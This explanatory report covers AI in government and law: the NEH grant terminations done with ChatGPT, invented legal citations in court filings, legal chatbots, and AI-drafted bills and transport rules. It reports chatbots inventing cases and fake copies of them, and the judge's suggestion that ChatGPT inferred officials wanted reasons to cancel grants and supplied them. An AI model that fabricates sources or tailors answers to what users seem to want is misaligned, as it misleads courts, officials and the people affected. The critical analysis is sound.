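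By then it had promised €30,000 to each affected parent, with more for those who could show greater losses. Roughly 69,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many of these were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Assessing these takes a long time because someone has to work out how a debt affected a family over ten years or more, including lost work, evictions and divorces.

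Fixing the model in the Dutch case was necessary, but it would have prevented only part of the harm. Even if the model had been perfect and had flagged only parents with missing receipts, the law as officials applied it would still have ruined many of them. If the law had been proportionate, a biased score would still have been discrimination, but it would usually have led to an intrusive check and a modest bill.

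### The US humanities grants

The third case began in March 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit, arrived to review grants awarded under President Biden. Within a month, more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million had been cancelled. The best account of how this happened is the federal judge's ruling of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

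NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, used ChatGPT to look for more DEI-related grants among those that staff had marked "N/A". He pasted in the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

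ChatGPT's answers were often absurd. It answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a museum of ornamental metalwork. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read literature about war. The judge treated the different answers for the two veterans' projects as evidence of a distinction based on race. The projects differed in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that race was the reason. But ChatGPT's explanations also suggest such a distinction, because in hundreds of cases the only reason it gave was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group.

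The question itself probably caused much of this. Almost any project in the humanities relates to culture or identity, so nearly all of them could meet a test worded "at all". A description of a few lines offers little evidence for answering no, and a forced yes or no leaves no room for doubt. McMahon suggested another cause, that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by asking the same question in neutral terms.

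Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that the decision was Fox's to make. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name, from an email address outside the agency. In the version dated 1 April, DOGE told grantees that their awards no longer suited the agency's needs and priorities, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT.

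Not all the cancellations resulted from ChatGPT's labels. According to the opinion, officials cancelled 1,057 grants solely because they had labeled them DEI. Some of those labels came from NEH staff's own ratings. Officials cancelled several hundred other grants, which had no DEI label, only because they dated from the Biden years. Only about 40 grants from that period were not cancelled.

Grantees found out how the selection had worked only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which contained nothing about the criteria, DOGE's role or AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government handed over about 3,700 more in January 2026, and these revealed the use of ChatGPT.

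McMahon found the mass termination unlawful on three grounds. The government punished grantees for their viewpoint and for a perceived link to the previous administration, which violated the First Amendment. It used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, which violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given it to the agency's chair. None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having been wrong. With a better model, the metalwork museum might have kept its grant, but terminating grants for their viewpoint would have been unconstitutional even if the model had identified them accurately.

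The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Under NEH (2026) guidance, a grantee who wants an award back must submit a form by a deadline, answer any further questions about the project and wait for a revised notice. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly associations that brought one of the two lawsuits have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS (2026).

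### Why the errors were hard to correct

Automation can change who is affected by errors and how easily they are corrected, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each and get 2% wrong. They make 2,000 errors, as does a system that decides the same 100,000 cases with the same error rate. The officials' errors are scattered, and a claimant who asks a second official to look again will probably get the right answer. The system's errors tend to fall on people who have something in common, such as irregular earnings, and running the case again gives the same result.

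The same uniformity can make mass errors easier to undo. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on it and refund them without asking each person to prove their debt was wrong. In the US, one court order covered about 1,400 grants because the judge found that officials had put them all through a common process. The Dutch authorities could not correct their errors in bulk, because the harm came from a mix of scores, investigations, labels and court rulings that differed from family to family.

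Before anyone can correct an error in bulk, though, someone has to show that it affects many cases, and all three governments left much of that work to the people affected. Australians had to find old payslips, Dutch parents had to find receipts, and American scholars had to go to court to learn why they had lost their money. Shifting the burden of proof also hides the error from the institution. Suppose an office sends 1,000 demands for debts that nobody owes. If 300 people object and win, and the other 700 pay because they have lost their records or fear a dispute, the office will record an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 100%. An institution that judges a system by its successful appeals will underestimate errors most among the people least able to appeal.

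Victims may also have to pay part of the cost of legal help. In August 2026, the court in the humanities case ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be kept in reserve in case the grantees' lawyers are entitled to a share. The lawyers had asked for 15%, but the judge pointed out that any money withheld could not be spent on the work the grants were meant to support.

The humanities grantees obtained a ruling about 13 months after the cancellations, much sooner than the victims of the other two schemes. This was probably partly because they were better able to fight back. They included universities and professional writers, and three large scholarly associations and the Authors Guild took up their case within weeks. Most people who received a Robodebt notice had only recently been on benefits and faced the department alone. The legal question was also different, and the US court did not have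 to work out what each grantee had lost.

Automation did help people seeking redress in one way, by leaving records. Fox's spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answer for each grant, so the judge could read hundreds of reasons and compare them. An official who rejects applications because of a private prejudice rarely writes it down. Such records help only if the institution keeps them and hands them over, and in this case it took a court order to get them.

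### Who answers for the decision?

In court, the US government argued that any discrimination in the choice of grants was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", she wrote. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reasoning, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon added that lawyers who file invented citations could make the same excuse, but most accept their punishment.

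She concluded that a government that adopts an AI system's classifications as part of an official action makes them its own for constitutional purposes. This clearly answers the worry that no one is responsible when an official relies on a machine. But it is one trial court's decision, it is under appeal, and the facts were unusually stark. Fox also testified that he agreed with some of the most contested answers, so the government could hardly present them as a malfunction. A future case may involve an official who did examine the output and approved it in good faith. A later section discusses experiments on whether such reviews catch errors. Laws that restrict automated decisions, also discussed later, may assign responsibility in other ways.

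Holding a state responsible is easier than holding individual officials to account. The Robodebt commission referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action, but put their names in a sealed chapter. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the civil service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Several had already left and could no longer face most penalties. In the Netherlands, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax office, partly because the state has immunity when it carries out its public duties. The Data Protection Authority fined the office €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality data. Because the office is a public body, taxpayers paid the fine, and they are also paying the compensation.

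## Why do invented citations and wrong legal advice keep getting through?

Lawyers have had public warnings since 2023 that chatbots invent cases, yet courts still find invented cases in filings. Better software has made these errors rarer, but those that remain are harder to spot. The people who could catch them are often short of time or assume that someone else has already checked.

### How a model invents a case

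A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations are easy to imitate this way because they have a fixed form. An English citation names two parties, then gives a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. A model trained on thousands of citations can answer a question about emergency housing with a plausible surname, a London borough and a number in the right range. If a case is famous, the most likely text is usually the real citation, because it appeared many times in the training data. On an obscure point there may be no real case to reproduce, but the model still produces a citation in the usual form. The software doesn't look the case up unless it includes a separate search.

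In a homelessness claim against a London council, the claimant's barrister cited "El Gendi v Camden", numbered [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No such case exists, and the number belongs to a judgment about a charity's business rates, according to the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The barrister denied using AI to write the document containing the citation, and the court never established where it came from. But a false name attached to a real number is what one would expect from software that imitates the form of a citation.

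Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citations does not help, since it answers by the same process. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an airline passenger's injury, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI-invented material.

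### What retrieval fixes

Legal research tools reduce the problem through retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching for sources before writing an answer. The software uses the lawyer's question to search real judgments, picks out the passages that seem most relevant, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The model invents case names much less often because it has real ones to use, and the lawyer can click through to the source.

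An AI model that searches for case law can still give a wrong answer. The search may miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has since overruled. The model may mistake the losing side's argument for the court's decision, or put quotation marks around its own paraphrase. In each of these errors the cited case is real, so searching for its name will not reveal the problem.

The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who put more than 200 questions to 2024 tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. One tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v.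 Casey*, a real and well-known case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Those rates are too old to apply to the products of late 2026, but the same type of error persists. In April 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

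Suppose 1 citation in 100 is false and errors are independent. The chance that a brief with 30 citations contains no false one is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 26%.

| Citations in the document | Chance of at least one false citation if 1 in 100 is false | If 1 in 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

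The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3,000 citations to bring the risk of a false citation in a 30-citation brief below 1%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that lacks material on one point is likely to invent several cases about it. The average would still be 0.3 false citations per brief, but they would be concentrated in fewer briefs.

The arithmetic also helps to explain why people stop checking. If it takes ten minutes to open a case and read the relevant passage, checking 30 citations takes five hours. A lawyer who saved six hours on drafting then saves only one hour overall. At this error rate, checking finds nothing wrong in about three briefs out of four, which makes the five hours feel wasted.

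### From one case to more than 2,300

In spring 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | MPR News |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
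| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The first figure is from MPR News (2025) and the latest is from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of the growth comes from better collection, since readers now send in cases and software helps find them.

Most of those caught have no lawyer. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 cases (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Most of these entries do not list the tool that produced the error. Of the 117 that do, most list ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 include a product sold to lawyers.

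The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He is probably right that the problem has peaked, but the recent figures are incomplete. The quarterly totals put 2,217 cases before October, but the whole database held only 2,184 on 10 October, so at least 33 older cases were added after that date. Rulings also come months after filings. Despite the decline, there were 1,273 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, more than the 944 from all previous years together.

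No one can turn these counts into an error rate, because no one knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin told the US broadcaster NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", as MPR News reported, and told Robert in November 2026 that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Both remarks can be true, because 2,334 is a tiny share of the millions of documents courts receive, and a judge who finds a false citation may simply ignore it. The database also becomes a poorer guide as errors shift from invented cases, which are easy to prove, to overstated readings of real cases, which can look like ordinary bad advocacy.

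UK counts also depend on what the compiler includes. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases from 2026 in England and Wales.

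Lawyers in court usually face an opponent with a reason to check their citations, but scientists mostly do not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

### Everyone thought someone else had checked

The clearest judicial account of how such material reaches a court is the English ruling of June 2025, in which the High Court of Justice heard two cases together. In one, a homelessness case, the barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that instructed her, an overstretched charity, did not normally check a barrister's citations. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, the centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the centre to pay the council £2,000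 each.

The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The claimant had done legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor copied it into a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the other 27 cases did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the point they were cited for, or had nothing to do with the subject. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The court took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone, since the judge was bound to notice.

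Large firms have more people to check their filings, but this does not always help. In April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings that contained AI-invented material. Before its lawyers can use AI tools, they must complete two training modules, which tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted in its letter of apology to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that someone had ignored the AI policy and that its separate review of citations had also missed the errors. The opposing firm found them. The list of corrections runs to dozens of items, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. It also includes mistakes that the firm attributed at least partly to its own staff, so citation checking on this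 motion was evidently weak even apart from AI.

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. He used an AI search tool to condense his arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the result himself. The brief attributed invented quotations to real cases. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not require further AI training, because he was already training others.

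Other lawyers have made the same kind of correction. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the court called this a cover-up. In California, lawyers removed two false citations a judge had pointed out and refiled a brief that still had about half a dozen AI errors. They treated the citation as the mistake, but if a model invents a case to support a proposition, the proposition may be wrong too, and someone has to research it from the beginning. In the London homelessness claim, the barrister had written that the council was obliged to provide housing during a review, while the statute says only that it "may".

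Government lawyers have made these errors too. The US Justice Department's misconduct office found that one federal prosecutor had filed invented quotations and then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Bot Mutiny describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". That statement cited no law that anyone could look up, and a defendant would have great difficulty showing that a line in it came from the software rather than the mother.

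### Does AI make legal work better or worse?

Court records are not enough to answer this question because they show only failures. Controlled comparisons are more favourable to AI. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published results for three legal research products and ChatGPT on about 200 US legal questions. The four systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. The specialist products did better than ChatGPT at citing suitable authorities. Short research questions suit software well because the answer is either in the sources or it isn't. The test shows less about how well these systems can decide which arguments to make for a client.

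The randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), comes closer to ordinary practice. Upper-level law students completed six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. For each task, the researchers assigned them o1-preview (an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons before it answers), Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), or no AI. Productivity, which combined the quality of the work with the time it took, rose significantly in five of the six tasks. The gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent. Both tools also improved quality, whereas older models had done little to improve it in earlier research.

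Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material. The work of those using Vincent, a retrieval-based tool, contained about as much invented material as that of students without AI, who made a few such errors of their own. This is good evidence that retrieval helps, at least when users are trained and expect someone to mark their work. Students in a trial have no clients or other cases to attend to, so they may also check more carefully than a busy lawyer would. Both systems are now old, and current models would very probably do better.

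A lawyer who uses a retrieval tool and reads the sources will probably do better work in less time, so the 2,334 embarrassing cases are not a reason for lawyers to stop using AI. The danger is that lawyers will use the tool and skip the reading. Firms that use software to write first drafts also need other ways to train junior lawyers, who used to learn by writing them.

### Advice to people without a lawyer

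New York City launched MyCity, its chatbot for business owners, in October 2023. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that the chatbot got basic law wrong. Besides its false advice on tips, it said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. City law forbids both. The city kept the chatbot online with warnings that it could be wrong. In January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

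Nobody could catch these answers as they went out. In court, the other side reads the brief, but a shopkeeper who asks a city website about cash payments gets an answer in private and acts on it. Wrong answers also harm people who never saw them, such as a waiter who loses tips or a tenant who is turned away. A warning label does little for these people or for the shopkeeper, who asked the city because checking the law was too hard.

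The main argument for using AI for legal help is that most people otherwise get none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that people often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. For them, it is fair to compare using AI with guessing or giving up.

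Suppose that 1,000 tenants facing eviction each have a valid defence, and that 200 of them would raise it unaided. If everyone followed the advice of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, 850 would raise it, which is 650 more than before. But 30 of the original 200, or 15%, would now drop a defence they would otherwise have raised. A city may reasonably accept that trade if it has no money for lawyers. The trade is harder to justify if a list of approved answers, written by people, would cover the most common questions, as it probably would for questions about tips, vouchers and cash.

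People without lawyers also find it hard to check the legal information they get. The High Court's ruling describes a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, who gave a tribunal nine invented decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. She asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal explained that anyone could read them for free on public websites, which she had never heard of. Another tribunal suggested that litigants ask the AI not to answer when it is unsure. The High Court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk and said that the critical safeguard is to check against an authoritative source. That is sound advice for a solicitor, but Mrs Harber would first have needed someone to explain what an authoritative source was.

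### When the judge uses AI

An error in a judge's order matters more than one in a brief, because the order binds people until it is changed. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. An intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for research, and the order quoted passages that were not in the cases it cited. A clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting, and the order referred to parties and allegations unconnected with the case (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, 2025). Both judges explained what had happened only after Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them.

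Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's approach looks more robust because a missing printout is obvious whatever tool the clerk used. Neals said the intern's law school already prohibited such use, so one ban had already failed. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) found other judges and law professors who thought courts had more to gain by embracing the technology.

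In a survey by researchers at Northwestern University, published in 2026, more than 60% of the US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about 22% did so weekly or daily. The researchers randomly sampled 502 judges, and 112 replied. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

### The rules courts have set

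Most courts have applied old duties to the new tools. In England, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, and that the same duty covers research they receive from others. It said the possible consequences range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. Because plenty of guidance already existed and had not worked on its own, the court said heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps, which it would ask about in future cases.

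American penalties vary widely. Among US lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including fee awards. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted their errors at once, which gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly. But $3,000 is a small deterrent for a firm that saves hours on every brief, particularly if it expects not to be caught, and damage to a lawyer's reputation probably deters more.

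Courts disagree about whether people should have to disclose their use of AI. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required one self-represented litigant, who had already filed false citations, to certify AI use. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for everyone and decided against it. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, only suggests that users consider whether to disclose. Guidance for English judges, first issued in 2023, tells them to check anything an AI tool provides and to keep confidential information out of public tools.

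Disclosure rules are weak in practice because people do not always know they have used AI. The barrister in the homelessness case eventually said that she might have relied on AI summaries at the top of search results without realising what they were. A rule about the citations themselves avoids this problem. One US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Courts can easily check that the authorities exist by looking up every citation in a database, and Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, for checking AI's work against court records. Checking that a case is cited accurately still requires someone to read it.

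## What goes wrong when AI drafts laws, regulations and policy advice?

Unlike a false citation in a brief, which affects one lawsuit, a mistake in a statute affects everyone the statute covers until the legislature amends the text or a court finds a way to avoid applying it. Even so, legislators, regulators and their advisers now draft with language models, often because they have too few staff to do all the writing.

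### Bills that take longer to repair than to write

Members of the US House of Representatives usually take their ideas for bills to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers write the statutory text. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write the text themselves. A person who had advised the office on AI told Politico that the office's lawyers spend more time fixing such drafts than they would need to write them from scratch, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026).

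This is one anonymous person's judgement, but it is plausible. A lawyer who starts from a member's one-page note chooses each term and knows why it is there, while one who starts from twelve pages of finished-looking text has to work out which details the member wanted and which the model supplied. The member's staff may not know either. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* also mentions a separate complaint that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the subject as deeply.

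The office already had a heavy workload. In the Congress of 2023-24, it prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments, according to its head's testimony to a House subcommittee (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). That is about 760 documents for each of its 68 attorneys over two years, or roughly three every two working days, although many must have been short or new versions of earlier ones.

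| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Attorneys in the office (second year) | Their average experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 2019-20 | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 2021-22 | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 2023-24 | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

The number of bills introduced per attorney hardly changed over these years (157 in the first row, 155 in the last), so hiring has kept pace, but the office has lost experience. By March 2026, according to Burke's testimony, which Stan summarises, the office had 78 attorneys and 58% of them had served less than ten years, up from 40% in 2018. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the attorneys who know an area of law best must also train the newcomers. If those attorneys have to repair chatbot drafts, they have less time for training.

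AI should not be blamed for the whole workload. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* connects the flood of AI text with a 72% rise in requests to the office between 2023 and 2025. Burke's figure covers only the first 60 days of each Congress, when requests rose from 3,271 to 5,623, and he did not attribute the rise to AI. Nearly four-fifths of the growth in House bills since 2015-16 had also taken place by the 2021-22 Congress, which was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the AI drafts as the latest strain on a Congress that has been losing capacity for decades. Over those 60 days, requests did grow much faster than introduced bills, which rose by 39%, and this would fit the AI explanation if a first draft now took almost no effort. But Republicans had also just added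 the White House and the Senate to their House majority, and members in a hurry to use that chance could have had the same effect.

Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave the example that AI cannot determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, according to Engadget. For someone who pays 22% tax on their last dollar of income, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. A better model would not necessarily solve this, because an instruction such as "help families with childcare costs" leaves the choice open. A human drafter would call the member's office and ask. The software can also prompt for a choice, but if it picks one without doing so, the member may never learn that there were other options.

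Some drafts reach the House without anyone having read them closely. In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that contained the words "Claude responded". *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill* (Novak, 2026) reports that Luna first wrote that her staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result. She later said the chatbot had worked only on the summary. The stray words did no harm, but a wrong dollar amount in the same summary would have got through just as easily.

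Other members use specialized tools. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes software that a group of House Republicans built to generate text that complies with the Byrd Rule, a Senate rule that keeps provisions with no effect on the budget out of certain fast-tracked bills. They used it for a plan containing $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. This task is more promising for AI than drafting in general, because a Senate official advises on whether provisions break the rule and opponents have good reason to challenge any that might.

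### How one letter changes a law

The typical errors are small. Suppose that a bill adds this sentence to an existing law on household energy:

> The Secretary shall pay each State $10 million a year to help with the heating bills of households described in section 7(b).

Suppose also that section 7(a) of the existing law describes households below the poverty line and section 7(b) describes households with a member over 75. If the sponsor meant 7(a) but the bill cites 7(b), a poor family with small children gets nothing and a rich couple of 80 qualifies. US courts sometimes correct obvious errors in statutes, but this one isn't obvious. Helping old people heat their homes is a sensible purpose, so a judge would have little reason to guess that Congress had a different one.

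The word "State" is just as risky. Engadget reports that AI drafts sometimes define it as the 50 states, which leaves out Washington, DC, and tribal nations. The invented programme costs $500 million a year under that definition, and $560 million if the drafter adds DC and the five inhabited territories. But if the drafter also adds the more than 570 federally recognised tribal nations, each of them is entitled to $10 million and the cost passes $6 billion. The tribes need a separate clause, and someone has to decide how much money it should provide.

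Software can catch some of these errors. The House's Comparative Print Suite, a program that shows how a proposal would change current law, returns an error if it cannot find the place the proposal is meant to change. This check should catch an amendment to a section that does not exist, but it would miss the heating clause because section 7(b) exists.

### Explaining and checking bills

In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested an AI system that writes first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe a bill clause by clause. The office was concerned about over-reliance and control of its data, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. Using AI for these notes is safer than using it to draft the law itself because the notes are not law, but an error in one can still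 mislead legislators, and courts may consult notes when a law is unclear.

Such notes might even expose drafting errors. If a model wrote a note on the invented heating clause from its text alone, it would describe the money as going to households with a member over 75, and the sponsor would probably notice the error. This works only if the model isn't also given the sponsor's account of the clause's purpose, because it might well describe that purpose and miss the error.

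Estonia's interest in AI began after the ordinary process missed a flaw in gambling legislation. The flaw let online casinos escape tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month in early 2026, and an AI error-finder built by a member of the public flagged it. Prime Minister Kristen Michal told Stokel-Walker that he had encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

An AI tool that checks bills for errors can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose it raises 50 alarms about a bill, only one is genuine, and a lawyer needs half an hour to check each. Finding the genuine error then takes 25 hours of work, which is well worth it if the error would cost €2 million a month. A drafting tool with 49 errors in 50 clauses, however, would be useless. The main danger with a checker is that it raises no alarms and legislators take this as proof that the bill is sound.

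### The plan to write transport rules with Gemini

A US regulation usually begins as a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice has a preamble, which explains the agency's reasons, and the binding text that will go into the Code of Federal Regulations. In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how to write such notices with a version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the plan to use Gemini this way in January 2026, from internal records and interviews with six employees.

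One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed it in, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice but seemed to lack the binding text that airlines and pipeline companies have to obey. Most of the words in a notice are preamble, which the presenter reportedly called "word salad", so the demonstration suggests that his estimate refers more to how much of the text Gemini can write than to how much of the work it can do.

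Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that staff should need no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He added that the department was "flooding the zone".

Using AI to draft rules faster does not make reviewing them faster. At 20 minutes a draft, one official could produce 24 draft rules in an eight-hour day. If a proper review of each takes two weeks, or 80 hours, that day's drafts would need 1,920 hours of reviewing, about a year's work for one person. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that an agency should produce no more AI drafts than it has people to review. But the Department of Transportation,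 which had 57,000 employees when President Trump returned to office, has since had a net loss of nearly 4,000, including more than 100 attorneys.

Staff objected that rulemaking takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One employee thought the presenter expected them to "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Academics who study AI in government were less hostile when ProPublica asked them, and several thought a closely supervised model could save time on research.

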